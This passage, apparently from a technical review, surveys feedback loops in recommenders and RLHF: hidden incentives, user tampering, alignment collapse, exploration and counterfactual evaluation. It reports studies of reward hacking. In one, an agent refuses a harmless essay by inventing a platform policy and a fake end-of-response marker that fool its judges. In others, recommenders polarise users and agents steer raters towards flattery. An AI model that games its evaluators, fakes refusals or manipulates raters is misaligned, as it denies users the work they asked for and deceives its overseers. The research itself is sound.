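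Engineers can remove the reward for changing an evaluator by altering the training method. But if the evaluator changes only as a side effect of the recommendations, that effect will remain until the recommendations change.

### Incentives that training hides

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's input data that the system's own behaviour causes. A recommender causes such a shift when it changes its users' interests, or when it drives some users away, changing the mix that remains. The shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

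An incentive to cause a shift is *present* if the shift would raise measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

Suppose some users are easier to predict than others. A recommender scored on accuracy would do better if the unpredictable users left, so the scoring creates an incentive to drive them away. Training that compares each prediction only with the click that follows hides this incentive, because the calculation doesn't link today's recommendation to who visits next week. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the performance measure stays the same.

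Krueger and colleagues often prefer to hide a system's incentive to change people rather than reward the system for keeping them as they are. They prefer this because good arguments and evidence also change people's minds, and such a reward would work against that.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments in which a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training reveals.

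The first is a prediction task in which the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers average zero and the loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both is best for the current step. But if the learner's prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total loss of 2 per step. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises the loss on that number by about 0.25 but removes the loss of 1 on the first, for a total of about 1.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a higher loss on the current step to reduce its loss on the next.

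In the second test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating earns a full point more at the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the agent should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because the agent is giving up reward now to improve its future conditions, which the designers had tried to rule out.

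### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the training itself. They used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After every set number of steps, it replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

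Agents trained this way often failed, although no individual learner looked ahead. A learner that happened to cooperate faced better conditions soon afterward, so it scored higher when the outer loop compared learners, and the outer loop copied it. Failure was more common in large populations because they were more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner. It was also more common with short intervals between comparisons because the outer loop had more chances to select.

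A longer time horizon explains only part of this, because failures also occurred with intervals of a single step. The researchers found a second mechanism with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move. The agent had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Most of its cooperative moves came during cooperative phases and earned 0, while most of its defections came during defecting phases and earned −0.5. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, even though defecting earns more whatever the previous move was. This is a small case of algorithmic confounding, and it means a short horizon doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

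### Rotating learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues tried context swapping, which runs several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward to improve its conditions, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit and gains an advantage in the outer loop's comparison. Swapping brought failures close to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten with intervals of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

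Swapping did not work well in their simulation of a news feed, where showing an article at the top always raises the user's interest in its topic. Each type of user also becomes more or less loyal to the platform, depending on how much they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

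The differences between the environments suggest why swapping failed. In the unit tests, the benefit of a sacrifice lasts one step, so swapping gives all of it to the next learner. In the news feed, every recommendation, even the most accurate one, raises a user's interest in something, and the increase persists. A learner can therefore shift its users without sacrificing anything, whereas swapping works by making sacrifices unprofitable. The outer loop also fills the population with near-copies of successful learners, so each learner probably arrives at users whom a similar one has already influenced.

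### Penalising shifts in preference

Engineers who can't hide the incentive can try to measure the shift in users' preferences and penalise it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on logs of what simulated users had seen and chosen, to predict how the users' preferences would change under a new recommender. They had to assume a rule connecting preferences to choices, because the logs didn't record preferences.

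To decide which changes to penalise, the researchers compared each user's preferences with two references: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, which they call natural shifts. The penalised recommender earned reward for choosing items that suited the user's current preferences and both references, with equal weight on each.

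The table shows how well the chosen items matched each set of preferences, totalled over each user's session. "Short-sighted" recommenders maximised immediate reward, and "long-term" ones maximised reward over the whole session.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | Long-term, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
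| At the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users' original preferences would have put the value of its items slightly below zero. The penalty raised the sum of the three scores for long-term recommenders from 6.33 to 16.05. The penalised recommender was trained on that sum, so the rise is less informative than the loss of engagement. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it was about 30% compared with the long-term recommender without a penalty, and a platform might not accept it.

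The researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the learned model of users, as a real platform might have to. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised recommenders correctly, and its estimate for the penalised one was close, at a sum of 15.15 against a true 15.52. But it estimated 7.17 for the unpenalised one, more than twice the true figure of 3.36. An accurate estimate matters most for that recommender, because it had changed users most.

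The researchers designed the environment behind these results to give a long-term recommender an incentive to change users' preferences. In it, users become more predictable when they hold certain preferences. The reference points are also debatable, since random recommendations still influence people, and a penalty for moving users away from their starting preferences would discourage a recommender from helping someone discover jazz.

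### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) describes another simulation. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking the left-wing source and a 10% chance for each of the others. Showing such a user right-wing content makes later clicks on left-wing content more likely. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on evidence that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

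They trained the recommender by Q-learning, this time giving weight to future rewards. For left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and in the second half switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It could not polarise centrists in the simulation, and it mostly showed them what they already liked.

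A much simpler recommender, which chose at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar reward. So the learner polarised its users for little apparent gain, and it did this each time the researchers retrained it. The researchers wrote the polarisation rule themselves, so the simulation shows that a learner can find such a strategy when the opportunity exists, but not how often that opportunity exists with real users.

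They say a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that it would not have made had the same training taken place in a world where recommendations didn't affect later preferences. A change in users therefore isn't enough to show tampering, because the recommender could have caused it as a side effect.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also distinguish between tampering with a user and tampering with a reward function. A recommender's reward function may be a rule, such as one point per click, that stays the same however much the user changes. When an agent is trained on an adaptive judge, the judge is the reward function, so an agent that changes the judge's parameters is tampering with its reward function. An agent that changes the tastes of the people who label the judge's data is tampering with users.

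The difference affects which remedies can work. Several proposed solutions to reward-function tampering assume that the reward has a correct setting that the learner cannot alter. A hidden answer key meets that condition, but the tastes of human raters may not.

### Retraining a judge over several rounds

Developers often retrain a judge on the agent's latest outputs to correct errors that the agent has learned to exploit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. The agent was a language model with 410 million parameters, and the judge had 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters and also supplied the measure of true quality.

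In each round, the current agent wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new judge on these choices and then trained the agent against it. The judge therefore adapted to the agent's answers, but its labels came from the large model, which was frozen and which the agent could not influence.

After one round, agents that had moved far from their starting point had true scores below zero. After four rounds, agents that restarted from the same base model each time kept positive scores even when they moved that far. Training each judge on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Training it on a sample from all rounds, no larger than a single round's data, worked only slightly better than using the latest data alone, so the amount of data probably mattered more than mixing old and new.

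Averaging the scores or parameters of successive judges did not clearly improve on using the latest judge alone. With larger judges of 160 million parameters, though, by the fourth round averaging the scores came close to the results of pooling all the data.

The agent's starting point made a large difference. When each round continued from the previous agent, the agent over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which left it less to learn from. Starting from a blend of earlier agents worked better on average but did not fix the worst runs. So a better judge does not necessarily repair an agent that has already learned to exploit a worse one.

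Even the best methods left a small amount of over-optimisation after four rounds, and most methods improved little after the third. These results also depend on a labeller that never changes, whereas human raters' standards can shift.

### The part of the gradient that training leaves out

In Wolf's experiment, the agent treated each judge as fixed while training against it. Gauthier and colleagues, who introduced the idea of alignment collapse, work out what this leaves out. Let θ stand for the agent's parameters and φ for the judge's. Let φ\*(θ) be the judge that results from retraining on the agent's outputs, and let *J* be the agent's average score, minus the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The full effect of a small change in the agent is

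d*J*/dθ = ∂*J*/∂θ + (∂*J*/∂φ)(dφ\*/dθ)

The first term shows how the agent should change to score higher with the current judge, and standard training uses only this term. The second term covers the agent's effect on the next judge. A change in the agent's outputs changes the judge's training data, which changes the judge's parameters and therefore the agent's scores. Gauthier and colleagues call this effect parameter steering.

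Suppose the judge scores one answer 8 when it deserves 5, and another 4 when it deserves 7. Retraining on correct labels should lower the 8 and raise the 4. The second term therefore penalises the overrated answer and rewards the underrated one. Standard training omits this term and pushes the agent towards the answer that scores 8.

Alignment collapse happens when this mistake repeats. The agent moves towards outputs that the judge overrates, often ones rare in the judge's training data. By the time retraining corrects those scores, the agent has moved on to other overrated outputs. In a simplified linear case, Gauthier and colleagues prove that the process settles at a stable point where the agent has overshot the best outputs available to it.

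Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds an estimate of the second term to the agent's reward. Calculating the term exactly is impractical for a large judge, so they use a simpler correction. In its basic form, the agent's reward becomes

*r* − *c*(*r* − *U*)

where *r* is the judge's score, *U* is true quality, and *c* depends on the strength of the correction and how easily retraining moves the score. If *c* is 0.5 for both answers, the overrated one gets 6.5 and the underrated one 5.5. If *c* is 1, each gets exactly what it deserves.

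This version requires the true quality of each answer, which developers usually don't know. A second version, called lookahead, estimates the judge's error by comparing its scores before and after its latest update. If the update lowered an answer's score, the judge had probably overrated that answer.

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. A frozen copy of the model, the oracle, supplied labels for an adaptive judge that could update only its final layer. At each of 500 steps, the agent wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and training made it more likely to produce the one with the highest score after any correction. A separate frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained agents' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

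Excluding ties, the version that consulted the oracle won 63.2% of its comparisons with standard training. The lookahead version won 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

The first result is weak evidence that foresight itself helped. The correction used the oracle's assessment of all eight answers at every step, whereas standard training used the oracle only to label the chosen answer for the judge. In addition, the oracle measured an answer's quality by its probability under the original model, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the agent close to its starting point.

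The lookahead version is a fairer test because it used the oracle only for labelling, as standard training did. Its advantage was small, and the p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would double it. The researchers also used only one random seed, so another training run might give a different result.

### Whether a learner should account for its influence

Krueger and colleagues want training to keep a learner from profiting from its influence on its own data, while Gauthier and colleagues want the learner to take that influence into account. A possible explanation is that this foresight helps when developers retrain the judge on true quality but does harm when the judge's altered verdicts become the standard.

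The mathematics of a simple judge supports this explanation. Suppose developers retrain the judge to minimise the average squared gap between its score *r*(*y*) and a label *l*(*y*), and the judge can add a constant to all its scores. After retraining, no constant can reduce the error further, so the average gap must be zero:

E[*r*(*y*)] = E[*l*(*y*)], with *y* drawn from the agent's outputs

An agent that accounts for retraining tries to maximise the left side of the equation, and therefore the average label. If the labels give true quality, the agent maximises true quality, even when the judge is too crude to score individual answers correctly. But if the agent can influence the labeller, it has a reason to do so, because higher labels also increase the left side.

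For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that an agent can write plain answers with a true quality of 1.0 or flattering answers with a true quality of 0.6. Raters always give plain answers 1.0, but they get used to flattery and give flattering answers 0.6 + 0.6*s*, where *s* is the share of flattering answers they read. The judge learns these ratings exactly.

An agent that treats the judge as fixed will move towards flattering answers only if those answers currently score above 1.0, which requires *s* to exceed two thirds. An agent with foresight maximises the average rating, 1 − 0.4*s* + 0.6*s*². This rises once *s* passes one third, so training by small steps will increase flattery from there. If all the answers are flattering, the average rating is 1.2 and the true quality is 0.6. Ignoring its influence on the judge therefore gives the agent a wider margin of safety but doesn't fully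 protect the raters.

The lookahead correction could make this worse. Suppose the share of flattering answers rises by chance from 50% to 60%, which raises their score from 0.90 to 0.96. Without the correction, training would still favour plain answers. If the correction adds the latest change in score, flattering answers score 1.02 and training favours them instead. The score rose because the raters had changed, but the correction handles the rise as if the judge had underrated flattery.

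Carroll's simulation allows a more direct test, because it includes short-sighted and long-term recommenders with and without a standard that the recommender cannot alter. Scores were based on users' starting preferences. When the recommender was rewarded only for current engagement, looking further ahead lowered the score from 1.99 to −0.08. With the penalty, which ties two thirds of the reward to fixed references, looking further ahead raised the score from 3.61 to 6.21. The explanation predicts both results. They come from a single simulated environment, though, and none of these studies includes an equivalent experiment that varies whether an agent can influence the people labelling a judge's data.

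Correct labels may also not be enough for the kind of judge developers use most often, which is trained on comparisons. Such a judge learns only the differences between scores, and adding a constant to every score leaves those differences unchanged, so the argument from the average gap fails. Gauthier and colleagues themselves note that the exact steering term can reward outputs that lead the judge to overrate them.

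Leaving out the second term is also not enough to train an agent without foresight. If developers run several agents with adaptive judges and keep the one with the highest score after retraining, they have built an outer loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied. The comparison favours any agent whose outputs have made its judge give higher scores for the same work. Scoring all the agents with one frozen judge, or against an answer key, would remove that advantage.

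Measures other than foresight can prevent alignment collapse. In Gauthier and colleagues' toy problem, larger judges helped, and keeping all past data also let the agent approach the best output under standard training. This fits Wolf's finding that pooling data from every round worked best. Developers who rely on human raters can try both measures before giving an agent a reason to influence the people who rate it.

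## Exploration: trying what the current model does not prefer

A recommender gets no clicks on items it never shows, and retraining reliably corrects a judge only on the kinds of output in its training data. The usual way to fill such gaps is exploration, which means trying or labelling unfamiliar options in order to learn about them.

Noise and diversity can both be mistaken for exploration. Noise changes which items a user sees, whether or not the system lacks information about them, and the system learns from the change only if engineers record the result and train on it. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a little noise even made users' interests change faster. Diversity is a property of the list, and a diverse list may teach the system nothing if it already has enough data to predict that the user likes jazz, chess and cookery and recommends all three. Exploration also doesn't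 require a diverse list, since a recommender may explore a single new topic by filling the whole list with it.

### Two rules for choosing what to try

Suppose users have clicked on item A in 500 of 10,000 showings (5%) and on item B in 3 of 100 (3%). A recommender that always picks the item with the higher click rate will never show B again, although 100 showings are too few to tell which item is better.

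UCB, the upper-confidence-bound rule from Jiang's simulation, gives B a larger bonus because B has had fewer showings. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe a simple version that the image-sharing platform Pinterest uses, in which an item with *n* showings gets a bonus of

α/√(1 + β*n*)

With the invented values α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, A's total is about 6.0% and B's is about 10.1%, so the recommender shows B. If B's rate stays at 3%, A's total overtakes B's again once B has been shown about 1,000 times.

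Thompson sampling, which Jiang and colleagues also tested, compares random draws from each item's range of plausible rates. A's range is narrow, so its draws stay close to 5%, but B's range is wide enough that its draw beats A's about a quarter of the time. As B is shown more, its range narrows and B wins less often, unless its true rate is higher than A's.

The starting range strongly affects how often a new item is shown. If the recommender treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible for a new item, the item's draw will exceed 5% in 95% of cases, and the recommender will almost always show it instead of A. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2026) instead sets the range so that a new item beats the current best with a probability the engineers choose. In a live test on a system that picks thumbnails for millions of users, a weak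 new thumbnail started with 10% of the traffic and lost most of it quickly.

The losses from exploration can also outweigh its benefits when feedback is slow and sparse. *OptiCover* (2026) describes a system for choosing cover photos, most of which have no click history. Thompson sampling at first did substantially worse than always showing the photo with the highest predicted click rate, and it closed the gap only gradually. The engineers settled on using the prediction 90% of the time and picking a photo at random the other 10% to collect unbiased training data.

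### What live recommenders gained

In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of making a recommender explore more. The recommender was trained by reinforcement learning on user responses, on a platform with billions of users. An entropy bonus rewarded it for spreading its choices more evenly over all items. A discovery bonus multiplied the reward for an item only if the user liked it and it came from a topic they had not interacted with in the past week.

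| | Accuracy | Variety of topics | Liked items from new topics | Live effect on enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | (comparison) |
| Entropy bonus | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | No significant gain |
| Discovery bonus | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |

The first three columns come from tests on logged data. Both bonuses produced the same variety, but only the discovery bonus raised the platform's measure of users' enjoyment, so variety alone cannot explain the gain. Over the six weeks of the live test, users with the discovery bonus engaged with more topics than the control group, and the difference grew. A version of the discovery bonus that counted an item as new when its creator was new to the user had no effect on enjoyment.

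Exploration can also help users other than those who see the unfamiliar items, which makes its value hard to measure. In an ordinary live test, two groups of users share one catalogue. If the exploring group discovers a good video, the recommender soon shows it to the other group too, and the difference between the groups disappears. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by dividing the catalogue, as well as the users, between the groups. Gudmundsson and colleagues credit that work with establishing that users engage more in the long run when the recommender has a larger pool of explored items to recommend from.

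*PIE* (Mahajan, Dharwadker and colleagues, 2023) reports a test on Facebook's video service that separated the effect of showing users unfamiliar items from the effect of learning from their responses. Strong connections between users and creators rose by 0.55% when users saw exploratory items but the recommender did not learn from their responses, and by 3.50% when it did. Another group saw no exploratory items, but its recommender trained on the data from exploration, and that group showed no clear change. The data therefore helped a lot, but only when the recommender kept showing users the kinds of items the data described.

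Pinterest has rebuilt its system since 2024 to give new images a better chance, and impressions of new images have risen by 350%. To measure the benefit, its engineers showed one group of users only images created before the experiment began. A second group also saw new images, and the engineers removed an equal number of random images from its pool to keep the two pools the same size. The gain in successful visits from new images was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America, and 49% larger elsewhere. The gain itself may still be small, since these percentages measure only its growth. Some of it may also come from the novelty of the images rather than from exploration.

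Explicit exploration accounted for a modest part of Pinterest's improvement. On one of its three main surfaces, the UCB bonus raised engagement with little-seen images by 3.12%, and a refinement that also uses each image's features added 5.32%. Better inputs to the ranking model, which had been underrating new images, added 18.52%. Gudmundsson and colleagues conclude that correcting a model's bias reduces the need to explore.

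A language model on a Google video platform now reads a user's viewing history and proposes both familiar and new topics. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this for over 30 days in *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale*. Watch time rose by 0.04%, active users by 0.03% and the number of topics users engaged with by 0.04%. Videos from the new topics got 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from familiar ones, but users were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The researchers take this as evidence that the ranking model overlooks videos people would enjoy. They may be right, but the same ranking model chose which of these videos to show, and filtering videos from new topics more strictly would also raise the share that people watch.

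These gains support the claim that exploration worked for recommenders, but most are small. They are also better evidence that exploration finds things people want than that it stops a runaway loop, since none of the tests measured how far users' interests had moved from where they started.

### Why agents lose variety

Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of an agent's outputs even when the judge is sound. Suppose training maximises the average score minus β times the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

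(reference probability) × e^(*r*/β)

where *r* is the score. If two answers start out equally likely, their scores differ by 0.5 and β is 0.1, the better-scoring answer ends up 148 times as likely as the other. Half a point may reflect a real difference in quality or a quirk of the judge, but the other answer nearly vanishes either way. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the answers with the top score.

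*User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case from YouTube. The team trained a language model to suggest new topics for viewers, using reinforcement learning against a reward model built from viewers' preferences. They describe no updates to the reward model during training, so it was apparently frozen. Training collapsed every time. After 5,000 steps, the share of suggestions in the required format had fallen from over 99% to 2%, and the language model kept repeating words that scored well, such as "cat", "BTS" and "toys".

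Models from different companies may also resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, which threatens human creativity in the long run. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time produce answers in just two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed those answers with several methods and found no support for the two-cluster description. They also object that the original study compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, since any set of answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

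The dispute concerns finished models, which share much of their training text, so we can learn little from it about how much similarity reinforcement learning causes. But Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt. A model that gives similar answers by default can therefore still produce others, and developers can ask for them when they want unusual answers to examine.

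Developers can also reward variety during training. If an entropy bonus with weight α replaces the penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(*r*/α). With α = 0.5, the half-point lead makes the better-scoring answer only 2.7 times as likely. The bonus preserves variety by weakening the score's influence equally whether the score is right or wrong. Results are accordingly mixed. In Chen's live test, the entropy bonus increased variety but not enjoyment. In Ding's small network, a similar bonus prevented the simplest collapse, but the network then collapsed another way.

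Chen's discovery bonus did better because it rewarded only novelty that users liked. Copying it for an agent would be risky. If a judge gives 8 points to a strange output that deserves 2, a fourfold discovery bonus turns the 8 into 32, far more than an excellent but familiar answer could receive.

### Exploration under a flawed judge

When a recommender tries an unfamiliar item, the feedback comes from the users whose preferences matter. UCB's optimism about unfamiliar items does limited harm because the next hundred users' responses correct it. (Clicks are an imperfect sign of preference, and exposure can change tastes, but the clicks still provide new information.) An agent trained on a language-model judge gets its feedback from the judge instead. If the judge is frozen and overrates an unfamiliar output, judging that output again repeats the mistake, so more trials shrink the exploration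 bonus without correcting the error.

More searching then tends to select outputs that the judge overrates by more. If all the outputs are equally good and the judge's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring of 10 outputs is overrated by about 1.5 points on average. The highest-scoring of 1,000 is overrated by about 3.2, though it is no better. Real outputs differ in quality, so searching can also find improvements. But Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that strong optimisation drives agents towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

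*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and smaller models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters trained on roughly 164,000 of these scores to become judges. Some judges gave a score straight away. Others, called reasoning judges, also trained on the large model's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. Each judge was then frozen, and agents trained against it for up to 1,200 steps. The agents explored only through ordinary random variation, with eight answers per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

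Agents trained on judges that did not reason received near-maximum scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold-standard model, a stronger judge, fell. The fall revealed a familiar problem, reward hacking. Larger training judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores rose instead, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. A developer who used the stronger model as an independent check would have concluded that the agents had made a breakthrough.

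Liu, Yu and colleagues then read the answers. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The agent refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then added three things: a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The gold-standard model treated the policy as real and gave the answer a score of 9. The researchers inspected 100 of this agent's answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

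A refusal to write a harmless essay is almost useless to the person who asked for it, so the late jump in score did not reflect better quality. The inspected example comes from step 1,100, so some of the slow early rise may have been real improvement. The researchers think the agents found their strategies after enough exploration, and the training method itself would produce a slow start and then a sharp rise. A trick that the agent tries once in 1,000 answers appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight, so it seldom affects training. Once the agent tries it in one answer out of ten, it appears in 57% of groups.

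The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this agent's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the 8-billion-parameter agent above Gemini 2.5. Liu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard model's instructions to target the trick, but the model still failed to detect it.

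An ordinary accuracy test would not have predicted which judges would lead to this. On existing answers, the non-reasoning 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold standard slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Yet agents trained on the larger judge scored poorly against the gold standard, while those trained on the smaller one scored well. The test contained no answers of the kind the agents later found.

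The trick apparently worked on the gold standard, a larger model, because the judges had learned to reason like it and picked up some of its weaknesses. An agent that found these weaknesses in a small judge could then exploit them in the large model. Other reasoning judges learned from the large model's scores but never saw its reasoning, and agents trained on them fooled only the judge they trained against.

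### Exploring through labels

A recommender has to show users an unfamiliar item to get a label for it. Developers training an agent can separate these steps by having the agent write unusual answers, sending those answers to people or to a reliable automatic check, and correcting the judge before the agent earns any reward for them. This seems closer to what recommenders do, because the label again comes from someone whose preference counts.

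The Facebook test offers some support, since most of its gain depended on learning from responses to exploratory items. Wolf's experiment also offers some support, since new judges trained on labels for the agent's latest answers reduced over-optimisation. The YouTube team's second attempt is a closer match. After reinforcement learning failed, Wang, Liu and colleagues left the topic-suggesting model unchanged and trained a separate scorer on viewers' responses to that model's own unusual suggestions. The model then produced five times as many suggestions as before, with more randomness, and the scorer picked the best. Viewers watched more of what they saw and engaged with more topics. The suggestions were slightly less novel than before but still more novel than those of the platform's other recommenders.

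That success could have come from collecting labels on unusual outputs or from dropping reinforcement learning, since the team did both. Choosing the best of a few suggestions optimizes against a scorer far less than thousands of training steps do.

The reasoning-judge experiment suggests that a common proposal, having people label the outputs about which the judge is least sure, would miss the worst cases. Each reward in that experiment was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. On a scale that stops at 9, an average of 8.9 requires a probability of at least 90% on the top score. The agents ended up with nearly the maximum reward, so the judges were nearly certain that worthless answers deserved the top score.

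Rare outputs are hard to find for labelling. When the agent uses a trick in one answer out of 1,000, people would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. By step 1,100, a handful of answers would have been enough, but the agent had already learned the trick. Picking out unusual answers could shorten the search, but most of them are merely bad, and the judge may already score them low. Focusing on rare outputs can also leave the judge with too few common cases, as happened in ONI when removing duplicate captions stopped the agent from learning.

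The source of the labels matters as much as the choice of outputs to label. Labels from a stronger language model would have made things worse here, because the stronger model gave the refusals top scores. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn more generally that evaluators and agents that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. The alternatives are human labels, which are expensive, and checks such as running a program, which cover only some tasks.

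Pinterest's method offers a better way to choose which answers people label. Pinterest cannot explore every new image, so it starts with those that look most promising and drops an image once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low. Developers could likewise send people the answers that the judge scores highly but that resemble few already labelled answers. They would use UCB to choose which answers people check, not to reward the agent. This rule targets answers that the judge overrates, because training moves the agent towards them. It would do less for good answers that the judge underrates, so people would still need to label some answers chosen at random.

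None of these experiments compares rules for choosing which outputs to label while keeping the number of labels fixed. Liu, Yu and colleagues' set-up would suit such a comparison if people supplied the labels instead of the gold-standard model. The useful measure would be whether any rule shows a person an invented policy before step 700, while the agent still rarely uses it.

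## Counterfactual evaluation: what would have happened otherwise

Exploration collects new evidence, but engineers also want to learn from the evidence they already have, especially how a policy they have never run would have performed. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked how the advertising system on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have performed while its data was being collected if engineers had changed it.

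Recommender engineers usually estimate what would have happened otherwise by reweighting old logs. Developers who train agents on language-model judges can do the same, although long answers make the method unreliable. They can also repeat the training from the start with a different reward, which is rarely possible with human users.

### Why a log favours the system that made it

Suppose a recommender showed item A 900 times and got 180 clicks, and showed item B 100 times and got 40. Users clicked on B 40% of the times it was shown, and on A 20%. An engineer then scores new recommenders by the share of these logged clicks they predict. A recommender that always picks A matches 180 of the 220 clicks, or 82%, and one that always picks B matches 18%. The test mainly measures how closely a new recommender resembles the old one. This is a result of the algorithmic confounding that Chaney and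 colleagues studied.

Users' own choices distort logs too, because people mostly rate things they expect to like. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) took a complete table of film ratings and revealed about 5% of it, making high ratings much more likely to appear. It then tested two flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some films that users had given one star, and the other made the same mistake with four-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but on the revealed ratings the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173. The ordinary test therefore ranked the worse predictor higher, because most of the one-star ratings that would have exposed its mistakes were missing.

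Splitting a log into groups can help, but only if engineers know which groups matter. On one sample of Bing pages, users clicked on the second advertisement 7.5% of the time when the top one had a high predicted click rate, and 6.2% of the time otherwise. A strong top advertisement therefore seemed to help the one below it. But when Bottou and colleagues also split the pages by the second advertisement's predicted click rate, it did worse below a strong top advertisement in both groups (4.8% against 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The likely reason is that people looking for something to buy click more on every advertisement. An unrecorded factor could reverse the result again. Choosing advertisements at random avoids this problem, because the choice doesn't depend on any hidden factor.

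### Weighting the log

If the old system chose partly at random, and engineers know the probabilities, they can correct for its choices. The inverse-propensity formula estimates the average result of a new policy π from the log of an old policy π₀:

*V* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ × π(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ) / π₀(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of displays, *x*ᵢ is the information the old system had about the user at display *i*, *a*ᵢ is the item it showed, and *r*ᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The propensity, π₀(*a*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ), is the probability that the old system would show that item to that user. The estimate gives a result more weight if the new policy is more likely than the old system to show that item to that user.

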